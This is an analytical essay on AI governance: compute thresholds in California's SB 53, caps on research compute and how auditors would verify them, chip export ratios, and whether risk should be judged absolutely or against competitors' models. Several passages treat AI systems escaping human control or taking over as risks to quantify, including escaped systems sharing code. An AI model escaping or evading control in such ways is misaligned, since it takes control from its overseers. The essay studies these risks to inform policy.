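California's Department of Technology must consider in its review whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. A fixed figure does well on all three, because a developer knows how many chips it plans to use and for how long, and so does the company that rents out the chips.

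A frontier-connected threshold requires the same information about the developer's own model, plus the compute of the largest run anywhere. That run may belong to a competitor that does not publish its compute, or to a laboratory in another country. Regulators could rely on outside estimates, but if McCandlish is right that outsiders overestimate Anthropic's training compute, they may overestimate other companies' compute too. An estimate of double the true figure would set the threshold at double its intended level and exempt models the law was meant to cover.

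A regulator could collect the totals in confidence and publish a figure once a year. Developers would then know the figure for the year, and only the regulator would need the secret data. The New York Stock Exchange similarly converted its percentage limits into points at regular intervals. Californian officials are already considering a related requirement. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that an expert panel wants developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development.

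### The leader can move the line

Even a well-measured frontier depends on what the developer of the largest model decides to train. Suppose a company has trained the largest model so far, using 10^27 operations, and plans five more models of 2 × 10^26 each. If the law sets its threshold at a tenth of the largest model's compute, it will cover all five. But if the company first trains a model with 3 × 10^27 operations, the threshold rises to 3 × 10^26, and the five smaller models are exempt, as are competitors' models of the same size.

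A company is unlikely to pay for such a run only to escape paperwork, but a run made for commercial reasons would have the same effect. The line can also only go up, because it depends on the largest run to date. If developers then switch to smaller, more efficient models, the line stays where it is, and most new models might fall below it however capable they are. Even a run that produced a useless model would count if the law referred to training runs and not to released models.

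The law could help reduce these problems by basing the line on the average of, say, the five largest runs from different companies, so that no single company could move it far. In the example, if four other companies have runs of 10^27 each, tripling the leader's run raises the average to 1.4 × 10^27 and the line to only 1.4 × 10^26, so the five smaller models stay covered.

Lawmakers could also combine a ratio with a fixed amount, using the smaller-of rule. If the threshold were a tenth of the largest run or 10^26 operations, whichever is smaller, models above 10^26 would stay covered however far the frontier advances. But the number of covered models would start to grow again once the largest run passed 10^27. The larger-of rule would keep that number low, but the threshold would rise indefinitely, along with the capabilities of the models below it.

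### Which way should the figure move?

Growth in compute and progress in algorithms call for opposite changes to a threshold. A threshold tied to the frontier rises tenfold when training runs become ten times as large, but one meant to cover the same capability has to fall to a tenth when methods become ten times as efficient. Anthropic has recommended reducing the threshold to a tenth in a period when the formula in Kumar and Manning's forecast would have raised it. A formula based on compute alone therefore cannot replace a person who looks at what recent models can do.

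Officials differ in how quickly they can act on such evidence. In the EU, the Commission can amend the figure itself, while in California the department recommends a change and a majority of the Legislature must then approve it. This gives elected politicians control but also lets opponents block the change. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, treats which companies the law should cover as one of the design choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

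The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. It reviewed only comments that arrived before 1 June 2026, and McCandlish's disclosure came six months after that deadline. But the department must also assess recent evidence, and the disclosure is directly relevant to the purpose of the definition. The law requires the figure to cover models at the frontier, and the present figure no longer does so if models that advance the frontier use fewer than 10^26 operations.

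California may also make the figure less important. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, published by the governor's office in November 2026, makes separate recommendations for new legislation, including safety standards for all AI companies, emergency shutdowns and a power to cap the compute that companies devote to research by AI systems. If lawmakers apply the standards to every company, the 10^26 threshold will not determine who has to meet them. But a duty that costs a large laboratory little could be too expensive for a university or a small start-up, so some threshold will probably remain for the more expensive requirements. None of these recommendations is law yet, as Wiblin stresses in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*.

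If compute is a first filter, as Heim and Koessler see it, missing a dangerous model is usually worse than including a harmless one. When the filter includes a harmless model, the developer has to notify the regulator and run some tests, after which the regulator can lift any further requirements. When it misses a dangerous model, no later stage corrects the mistake, because nobody has a duty to run the tests. This is a reason to prefer a threshold closer to 10^25 than to 10^26 and to keep the duties at that level light. Stricter safeguards can then depend on what the tests show the model can do.

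## Does capping a share of computing power limit what can be done with it?

A compute threshold such as California's determines which models a law covers, but it doesn't limit how much computing power companies can use. Larsen and Dean's November 2026 proposal would limit that use directly by capping capabilities R&D at 15% of computing power, with outside auditors checking compliance.

Capping capabilities R&D at a constant share of a company's compute delays the work but doesn't limit it permanently, because the permitted amount grows as the company adds chips. At recent growth rates, the compute used for capabilities R&D would return to its level before the cap within one to two years. Keeping it lower for longer would require a fixed limit, a falling share or a cap on growth, and someone would still have to tighten any of these as training methods improve.

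### How auditors would check the share

The proposal starts with what Larsen and Dean call verified compute allocation disclosures. A company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, on what type of chip and for how long. It then sorts the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, using AI classifiers and manual review. Because newer chips do more work per hour, the company converts all hours into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100.

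The company publishes the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it did not count as capabilities work. A third-party auditor verifies the disclosure.

Larsen and Dean define capabilities work as any use of compute that helps make models more capable, even if it also helps safety. This includes experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models inside the company to support any of this work. They concede that the definition has many edge cases, but think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company cannot use compute outside the cap to advance capabilities much.

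The example shows a company before and after it moves compute away from capabilities R&D. Its rounded figures add up to slightly less than 100%.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other R&D, including safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Some of the compute that serves customers also advances capabilities, because the company trains on the results. In the example, this adds 2 percentage points before the change, bringing the total share of compute that advances capabilities to 66%.

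Larsen and Dean do not think the basic procedure would withstand a company determined to cheat. With additional measures, they expect auditors to limit the error to about 6% even under strong pressure. If that means 6% of the whole fleet, a company under a 15% cap that reports 15% might really use 21%, 40% more than the cap allows. The same error would matter much less under a cap of 60%.

Larsen and Dean worry most about capabilities work that a company classifies as something else, and about work on outside compute that its records don't cover. Either can happen without deliberate deception. They therefore want companies to state explicitly that they do neither, first in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and later in financial disclosures, where false statements carry real liability.

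A fixed limit on R&D compute would need much the same audit as a limit on its share. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost every proposal to slow AI development needs one, because a company could otherwise break the rule by using compute that nobody monitors.

As with any share cap, a company can raise its allowance by increasing the total. If idle chips count toward that total, then under a 15% cap, adding 20 unused units to a fleet of 100 raises the allowance from 15 units to 18.

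The averaging period matters too. If the company only has to average 15% over a year, it can put its entire fleet on capabilities R&D for 55 days and do none for the rest of the year. Averaging over two weeks reduces this to about two days at a time.

### How growth restores the old amount

Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 64 for capabilities R&D. A 15% cap cuts this to 15 units. If the company's total compute grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, the cap allows 37.5 units after one year and the original 64 after about 19 months.

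In general, let s be the share before the cap, r the capped share and g the factor by which the fleet grows each year. The old amount returns after

t = ln(s/r)/ln(g)

years. A stricter cap adds less time than one might expect. Lifland uses a 10% cap as an example, and with the same growth it would restore the old amount after 24 months, only five months later than a 15% cap.

While the cap lasts, the computing power the company uses for capabilities R&D stays 19 months behind where it would otherwise be, but grows at the same rate. Without the cap, it would have reached 160 units after one year and 400 after two.

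The delay could be even shorter, judging by Anthropic's accounts. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company's compute bill rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Training, research and internal use made up at least 66% of the 2026 bill, close to the share in Larsen and Dean's example.

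Fifteen percent of that bill is $1.34 billion. A year earlier, by the same estimate, Anthropic spent at least $1.20 billion on training, research and internal use. A 15% cap in 2026 might therefore have taken the company back only about a year. The comparison is rough because a dollar bought different amounts of compute in the two years and some internal use would not count as capabilities R&D. If fleets grew as fast as this bill, compute in the worked example would return to its old amount after 13 months.

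The cap's effect would last longer if computing power grew more slowly. Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds a year to the time needed to obtain more. If fleets grew by only 50% a year, capabilities R&D would take about 43 months to return to the amount of compute it had before the cap. Epoch AI notes that laboratories could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of the fleet. A share cap prevents this, so it restricts companies most when they cannot get new chips quickly.

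### Fixed amounts, falling shares and caps on growth

The table compares four rules that all allow 15 units at the start, for a fleet that grows 2.5 times a year.

| Years after the start | Whole fleet | Constant 15% share | Fixed 15 units | Share that halves every year | Growth of at most 25% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | 250 | 38 | 15 | 19 | 19 |
| 2 | 625 | 94 | 15 | 23 | 23 |
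| 3 | 1,563 | 234 | 15 | 29 | 29 |

The last two columns match because half of 2.5 is 1.25. They would differ if the fleet grew at another rate. If it grew fourfold a year, a share that halves every year would allow 120 units after three years, while the cap on growth would still allow 29. If it grew by only 50% a year, the halving share would allow 6. A regulator who cannot predict how many chips companies will buy therefore has more control with a cap on growth.

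A fixed cap gives the most control over compute but becomes hard to maintain. After three years it would leave capabilities R&D with about 1% of the fleet, and companies would press for a higher limit.

Repealing a fixed cap would also have a larger effect than repealing a cap set as a share. Chips that serve customers can be switched to research, so a company could go back to using 64% of its fleet, or 1,000 units, for research almost at once. That would be about four times what a constant share had allowed and 67 times the fixed amount. A cap that is likely to be lifted suddenly may therefore be safer as a share.

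Lifland describes a similar danger with software. If a rule delays only large training runs, researchers can keep developing better methods, and progress may come in a burst once the runs are allowed. In the meantime, China or others could steal the unused methods. A cap on all capabilities R&D reduces the build-up of unused methods because it restricts experiments as well as training runs.

Better training methods weaken these limits, just as they weaken compute thresholds. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that better methods make training about 3.5 times as efficient each year. At that rate, a training run on 15 units could match one that used 64 units 14 months earlier. But methods would probably improve more slowly if companies had less compute for experiments.

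The same paper's theoretical model, which takes this into account, implies that halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of AI systems' time horizon, the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. If that is right, capping compute at a constant share delays progress once and then lets it continue at the old rate, while capping the growth of compute keeps progress slower. The evidence is limited. The paper found the roughly linear relationship that its theoretical model predicts between the logarithms of training compute and time horizon within two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

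Under most proposals, somebody would adjust the limit. The AI Futures Project wants the government to adjust the minimum shares for customers and safety research as it measures the models' capabilities. felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, argues that a complete pause does not maximize the time available at the most critical levels of capability, and prefers several restrictions on R&D compute that change over time. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, would start moving resources away from the riskiest research only after automated AI research passed a threshold for severe risk.

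Lifland distinguishes such conditional rules from unconditional ones, such as a 10% cap that stays in force throughout rapid progress. A conditional rule avoids unnecessary restrictions but depends on tests that detect the danger in time, whereas an unconditional cap can start without them. A sensible combination would be to start with a constant share and lower it whenever measured capabilities rise too quickly.

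### How much would a 15% cap slow progress?

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They use the term for a period in which AI systems improve their successors so effectively that progress accelerates sharply. They call the estimate rough and say they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal. They also think a year would probably be too short to prevent AI systems from taking over, so they argue that governments should use the time to adopt a more durable policy, such as an international agreement.

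A related calculation, *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, uses the AI Futures Model, a mathematical model of AI progress, to estimate how much progress would slow if a company lost nine tenths of its R&D compute just as rapid progress began. The median estimate is that progress would be about six times slower, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8.

The slowdown is less than tenfold because research on better methods slows less than training does. Right after the cut, the company does a tenth as much training, so its models improve a tenth as fast. But by the time it reaches a given level of capability, it has better methods than it would have had at that level without the cut, and these make up for some of the lost compute.

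If k is the factor by which R&D compute falls, the model's assumptions lead to a slowdown of

N = k^((a + b)/(1 + b))

Here a measures how strongly research depends on compute for experiments, and b measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find. When b is very large, research brings little benefit and N approaches k, the full tenfold slowdown. When b is zero, N is k^a, which reflects only the reduction in research effort. If a is 0.5 and b is 1, a tenfold cut slows progress by a factor of 5.6.

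Going from 64% to 15% reduces R&D compute by a factor of 4.3. With the values that produce the median result for a tenfold cut, progress would be about 3.1 times slower. A stage that would otherwise take six months would take about 18.5 months, a delay of about a year. This matches Larsen and Dean's figure, but their figure may not come from this formula, and the match depends on assuming a six-month stage. If the stage would otherwise take three months, the delay would be about six months.

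The model also holds the fleet constant after the cut. A share cap lets R&D compute grow, which would shorten the delay. The model assumes the company cuts experiments, automated researchers and final training runs in equal proportion, but a company that can choose where to cut would lose less. On the other hand, the model treats training as one continuous run. If some advances require a company to restart training from scratch, less compute would slow it more than the model predicts.

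### What would it cost, and would China catch up?

The slowdown also depends on how strongly research speed responds to compute. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one may do research about 1.9 times as fast. If the same relationship holds for a cut, reducing capabilities R&D from 64% to 15% of compute would slow research by a factor of about 2.1. These diminishing returns make the cap a weaker safety measure, but a company or country also gives up less by accepting it.

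Companies would probably object that capping the share of compute they use for research would reduce their income. The larger loss would come later, if a capped company had to compete with rivals that had continued to improve their models. In the short run, the company could sell much of the compute it took away from research. Anthropic earned $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, and it said in a filing quoted by Tom's Hardware that "customer demand exceeds available compute". It is uncertain how much more customers would buy, and at what price.

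A cap that applies to every company reduces that problem. Fist and colleagues want any intervention to avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious laboratories, and a voluntary cap would disadvantage them unless competitors joined. Larsen and Dean hope that verified disclosures would at least let a company prove it had slowed down, which could encourage others to follow.

Parrack adds that fast development causes setbacks of its own. OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. A steadier pace might avoid some of these, although nobody has shown that it would make up for a large cut in research.

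The objection about China is harder to settle. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones, and that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not learn from American progress. Chinese companies learn by training on the outputs of American models (distillation), copying published techniques, and buying the same training materials later at lower prices. If American models improve more slowly, Chinese developers have less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting American companies' compute or methods would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

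The argument that the United States could accept a 15% cap without falling behind depends on estimates of how much more compute American companies have, and these vary widely. Suppose a Chinese laboratory keeps 64% of its fleet on capabilities R&D while an American one is limited to 15%. If the American laboratory has 3.5 times as much compute in total, which is Parrack's ratio for individual laboratories, it would have only 82% as much for R&D as the Chinese one. ChinaTalk cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top American laboratories have 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. At that ratio, the American laboratory would have 3.75 times as much for R&D.

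Parrack relies more on the national totals, which favour the United States by about nine to one. He argues that even if both countries had equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China across the economy and the military. He considers several ways this could fail, including export controls collapsing and China pooling all its compute while American companies remain separate.

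He also suggests limiting American R&D spending to, say, twice China's. This relative limit would protect the American lead, but it would rise whenever China spent more, however dangerous the research had become. If China adopted the same rule, each country's increase would allow the other to spend more, and neither would be restrained. China's spending is also harder to verify than a company's own use of its chips.

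### California's proposed cap

California may be the first government to gain the power to cap research compute. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the state's AI laws by 16 November, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He released the resulting report on 18 November, and it focuses partly on recursive self-improvement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to design more capable successors.

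The governor's announcement, reproduced by Random Lengths News, proposes the "power to cap the development and use" of recursive self-improvement. Wiblin describes this as a relative limit. In his account, companies would report quarterly how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research, and the state could cap that fraction if it judged the risk unacceptable. He gives no percentage. The CalMatters summary of the recommendations mentions "government limits on the use of AI to design AI", also without a number.

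The proposed Californian cap covers only research by AI systems, while Larsen and Dean's also covers training runs and experiments that people direct. A company could stay within the Californian cap by having people run more of its experiments. This would leave human researchers in charge but might slow progress less than Larsen and Dean's cap would. Wiblin warns that the law has to define AI research so that companies cannot avoid the cap by relabelling their work.

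A cap on the quarterly average would also allow large bursts unless the law limited shorter periods too. Under a 15% cap, a company could put all its computing power into AI-run research for almost two weeks each quarter.

The Legislature was due to return on 7 December 2026, when members could introduce bills based on the recommendations. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, welcomed the report and mentioned safety standards, independent verification, incident reporting and the power to order shutdowns. Wiblin points out that Becerra did not mention the cap.

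A law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure could apply as soon as the governor signed it, but it would need a two-thirds vote in both houses. A law passed by simple majority in a special session would take effect about three months after the session ended.

A percentage cap would allow more compute if it were introduced later. If the company in the worked example has 100 units of compute in January 2027, a 15% cap introduced then would allow 15 units. A year later, when the company would have 250 units, the same percentage would allow 37.5. To keep the limit at 15 units, lawmakers would have to lower the percentage to 6% or write the limit as a fixed amount.

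### Percentages in chip export rules

The United States has also used shares to control where computing power is located. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted importing countries into three tiers, as the ChinaTalk discussion *EMERGENCY EDITION* explains. One concern was that Chinese companies could use advanced chips in other countries' data centres. Dylan Patel, a chip analyst, said there that Malaysia alone had added about three gigawatts of capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

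The rule combined relative and absolute limits. Large companies from the United States and its closest allies could get a general authorization to build data centres abroad. In return, they had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in top-tier countries and no more than 7% in any single middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

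Many other purchases in a middle-tier country counted against a fixed national allocation. For 2025 to 2027, the allocation was 790 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, or about 50,000 H100 chips.

The percentage limits would have let each company place more chips abroad as it grew, while the national allocation for other buyers stayed at about 50,000. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have placed 70,000 of them in one middle-tier country, and a company with ten million could have placed 700,000 there. The percentages would have kept most of each company's computing power in trusted countries without limiting the total amount it could build elsewhere. The national allocation did set a fixed maximum, but it would have become outdated as demand grew.

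These limits were never really tested, because in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

A US rule of January 2026 used a ratio to limit chip sales to China. It allowed officials to consider licences, case by case, for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. As published, it limited the total processing performance of a product shipped to China to 50% of the amount shipped to customers in the United States. If American customers bought a million of one of these chips, Chinese customers could buy up to 500,000.

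This ratio reserves most of the supply of each chip for American customers, but it does not limit what China can do with its share. The Chinese allowance for a chip doubles if American purchases of it double, so a seller can raise the allowance by selling more of that chip at home. However, American customers who switch to a newer model no longer add to the allowance for the old one. To keep China below a particular level of computing power, a government would need to set a fixed total across all products.

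## Should a new model's risk be judged on its own or against what already exists?

Caps on research compute can delay a new model, but once it exists, its developer has to decide whether it is safe enough to release. The developer can set an absolute risk threshold, the highest acceptable probability of a stated harm. It can instead consider only marginal risk, the risk the model adds to a baseline such as the tools people already have.

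Marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, is often the better guide to what a single release changes, but it depends heavily on the baseline. If a company compares each model with its predecessor, or with a careless competitor's model, the total risk can keep rising while every release looks acceptable. Fixing the baseline at a set date prevents this. Someone still has to limit the total risk, because small increases from many developers can add up.

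### Thresholds for total risk

Regulators in several industries limit total risk. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those figures, operators have to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines whether AI companies should adopt similar thresholds.

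Most AI companies use capability thresholds instead, according to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as give a novice useful help with a biological weapon, and requires stronger safeguards once a model can do it. Companies can test for such capabilities fairly directly. But Koessler and colleagues observe that companies seem to focus more on whether a capability could cause large-scale harm than on how likely that harm is. Two capability thresholds may therefore allow very different amounts of risk.

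A risk threshold in a common unit, such as expected deaths per year, would apply one standard to both cyberattacks and biological weapons. It would also make it harder for a company to test a model and then decide that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Companies would be free to find cheaper or better safeguards, as long as the risk stays below the threshold.

The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the worst outcomes are rare or have never happened. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers and weak points in society's defences. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a summary of an expert discussion at the AI Action Summit, records the same doubts about copying the approach used in aviation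 and nuclear power. Some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

When estimates of a model's risk vary widely, a company can choose the lower ones to justify releasing it. If they range from one in 100,000 to one in 100, for example, a threshold of one in 1,000 does not settle the decision. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could check the estimates or require companies to involve outside assessors. A different assessor could also estimate each stage of an attack, so that no assessor sees directly how their estimate affects the decision.

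Even a perfect estimate of risk would not settle how much risk to accept. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, limits in different industries and countries range from a chance of one in a million per year to one in 100 billion. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and for now base most decisions on the capability thresholds. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide what risk is acceptable.

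### An allowed increase

In Koessler and colleagues' example of a risk threshold, the probability that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. For instance, if the probability of a billion-dollar attack in a given year is 2% and the threshold allows an increase of 0.1 percentage points, a new model may raise it to at most 2.1%.

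In symbols, let p₀ be the probability of harm under the baseline and p₁ the probability once the new model is available. A company can choose among three limits:

- total risk: p₁ ≤ T
- marginal risk in absolute terms: p₁ − p₀ ≤ m
- marginal risk as a ratio: p₁ ≤ (1 + r) · p₀

The second limit caps the increase in risk over a baseline at a fixed number of percentage points. Koessler and colleagues prefer it to the third for harms that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks. They point out that a 5% increase in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% increase in deaths from shark attacks.

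For a harm that could not happen without AI, such as a system escaping human control, p₀ is zero if the baseline is a world without AI. Marginal and total risk are then the same.

Marginal risk is generally easier to measure than total risk, though less so than it may seem. Suppose a trial finds that amateurs complete a dangerous laboratory task 2% of the time with a search engine and 12% of the time with a new model. The trial measures the increase per attempt, 10 percentage points, without anyone having to predict a catastrophe. But calculating the increase in yearly risk also requires an estimate of how many attempts people will make. With five attempts a year, the model adds an average of 0.5 successes, and with 50 it adds five. An absolute limit on marginal risk therefore requires some of the same uncertain estimates as a limit on total risk.

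### Which baseline?

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes several baselines for marginal risk. The table applies four of them to the invented trial above, in which amateurs succeed 12% of the time with the new model.

| Baseline | Success rate with the baseline | Increase from the new model |
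|---|---|---|
| No AI, only a search engine | 2% | 10 points |
| Best models of 2023 | 3% | 9 points |
| The company's previous model | 10% | 2 points |
| A competitor's model with weak safeguards | 12% | None |

A company allowed to add at most 3 points could release the model under the last two baselines but not the first two, even though the model and its users are the same in each case.

A new model's risk can legitimately be compared with several baselines. Under its safety framework, Amazon assesses how much help a model gives beyond published research and existing tools such as internet search. The UK's AI Security Institute compared an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an earlier version, which shows what changed between them. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the test for novel chemical and biological weapons is whether a model could replace scarce experts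 that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. This baseline stays the same when Anthropic or anyone else releases a better model.

A competitor's model is the most questionable of the four baselines. Williams and colleagues remark that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a rival had killed more passengers. They found a partial precedent in biosecurity, where one more laboratory working with a virus adds relatively little risk if several already do. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, while AI companies mostly are not.

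### Clauses about competitors

By October 2025, thirteen organizations had published safety frameworks for advanced AI. Williams and colleagues found that the frameworks of at least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

The policies differed in how much weight they gave to what already existed. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. Google DeepMind's allowed weaker security for a model that was no more capable than public models with weaker security. Microsoft considered what a model added to existing tools, including models that anyone can download. Amazon's policy also referred to existing tools, but these might not have included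 rival models.

OpenAI attached the most conditions to lowering its safeguards. It had to confirm rigorously that a competitor had released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and share information to support that claim.

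A company must establish three things before it lowers its safeguards on these grounds, and Williams and colleagues explain how it can get each of them wrong.

1. The competitor's model has passed a capability threshold. Companies find this hard to judge even for their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards while still unsure whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. For a rival's model, a company may have to rely on published test results, which can be incomplete or exaggerated.
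2. The competitor's safeguards are weaker. Some safeguards are secret, and others do not show in a model's behaviour. Two companies may also achieve the same protection by different methods.
3. Lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. The company has to decide what "meaningfully" means and predict how users and attackers will respond.

Errors in the second step can lower standards even if nobody is careless. Suppose two companies each block 95% of dangerous requests, but each underestimates the other's rate by 5 percentage points and then matches its estimate. The first company drops to 90%. The second estimates that rate as 85% and drops to 85%. After six such moves, the first company blocks 70% and the second 65%. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the competitor guards against this only if OpenAI knows how protective the competitor is.

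That promise also makes the minimum level of protection depend on the competitor's. If a rival blocks 20% of dangerous requests, a company that blocks 21% is more protective. Only the separate condition about overall risk could then prevent a large reduction in safeguards, and OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met that condition.

### Does matching a careless rival add no risk?

Suppose a company correctly establishes that a rival's model is just as capable as its own and has weaker safeguards. The argument for matching those safeguards is that anyone who wants to do harm can already use the rival's model, so one more source makes no difference.

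Judging a new model only against existing ones is wrong for accidents, because harm grows with the number of users. Suppose a rival's chatbot has 10 million users and gives one in a million of them dangerously bad health advice each year, causing ten cases. A more careful company has 100 million users and a rate one tenth as high, so it also causes ten. If it relaxes its safeguards to the rival's level, its own cases rise to 100 and the total rises from 20 to 110. That is more than five times as many cases, even though neither chatbot is more dangerous per user than the rival's already was.

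The argument works better for deliberate misuse, since a determined attacker can choose the model with the weakest safeguards. But the attacker must know which model that is and be able to switch to it easily, and Williams and colleagues question both conditions. An attacker might keep using a well-known chatbot without realizing that an obscure model would help more, or might lack the hardware and skill to run a downloadable one. If the company behind the well-known chatbot relaxes its safeguards, it helps attackers who would not have used the other model.

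The models must also be no more dangerous together than separately. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely, because models have different strengths. One might be better at planning an attack and another at writing the software for it, so two models together could give an attacker enough help even if neither could alone.

The case for matching is weakest for loss of control, because a second risky system adds another chance for something to go wrong. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2%. Williams and colleagues add that escaped systems might exchange code or strategies, which would make the combined danger greater than the sum of their separate risks.

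A related problem affects tests of whether harm would have occurred without a particular model. Meta's framework used such a test, applying its critical threshold only to models that were essential to a catastrophic scenario. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models in the same week, and an attacker could use either one. Neither model reaches the threshold, because the attacker could still use the other, even though removing both would prevent the attack.

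Courts have faced this problem before. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused his cancer. Each mine could argue that he would have become ill without its asbestos, but some legal systems would hold all of them liable. An AI company that recognizes a danger and adds safeguards, then removes them because of a competitor, may be in an especially weak position, since it can't claim the harm was unforeseeable.

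### Ten small increases

Suppose a company accepts any model that is at most 10% riskier than its predecessor. After ten releases, the risk can reach about 2.6 times the original level (1.1^10). If the first model had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the last could have a 2.6-in-10,000 chance. With five releases a year, this would take two years.

Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, after the story of a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating up. It can happen within one company or across an industry in which each developer treats the others' latest models as normal. A single careless developer can also cause a sudden drop in safety if several others lower their safeguards in response.

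If the company always measures the 10% limit from the first model, the tenth model may be at most 1.1 times as risky as the first, not 2.6 times. The company can still release more capable models, but it has to improve its safeguards enough to offset the added danger. An absolute threshold of 1.5 in 10,000 would allow four 10% increases and stop the fifth, which would bring the risk to 1.6 in 10,000.

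Fixing the baseline at a date does not stop risk from accumulating across companies. If ten developers each add a tenth of the original risk, the total doubles even though each has complied. An absolute threshold for each model has the same weakness. Twenty models that each have a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe have a combined chance of about one in 500, if the risks are independent.

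A threshold therefore has to state how many sources of risk it covers. American regulators of rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each from debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, about the same total. An AI regulator could similarly set one limit for all advanced models combined and divide it among developers. A company cannot do this alone, because it does not control other companies' releases and often does not know their risks.

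Fixed baselines also become outdated. Suppose a harmful technique was secret in 2023 but has since appeared in textbooks. A comparison with 2023 would count a model's knowledge of it as added risk, even though removing that knowledge would now protect nobody. A regulator could update the baseline for such outside changes, but to prevent drift it would have to exclude changes caused by the AI industry itself. The GHG Protocol applies the same principle to climate targets.

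### What speaks for marginal risk

Judging a model by total risk alone can mean blaming it for harm that was already possible. If criminals carry out a certain kind of fraud 1,000 times a year without AI, and 1,001 times after a model's release, the model is responsible for at most one case. A threshold of 900 cases a year would rule out the release, even if the model had instead prevented 50 frauds and caused none. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues usually favour limiting the increase in risk where AI worsens an existing one.

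Anthropic argues more broadly that one company's restraint may achieve little. If Anthropic paused development to build better safeguards while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protection would set the pace of development. Anthropic would also lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy, so the world might end up less safe.

The benefit of one developer's restraint depends on the kind of harm. If five developers each have an independent 1% chance of losing control of a system in a given year, there is a 4.9% chance that at least one will. If one developer stops, this falls to 3.9%, a reduction of about a fifth. But if all five models could assist an attack equally well, withdrawing one might change nothing. The argument for matching competitors is therefore stronger for misuse than for accidents and loss of control, and a company that makes it should specify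 the harm.

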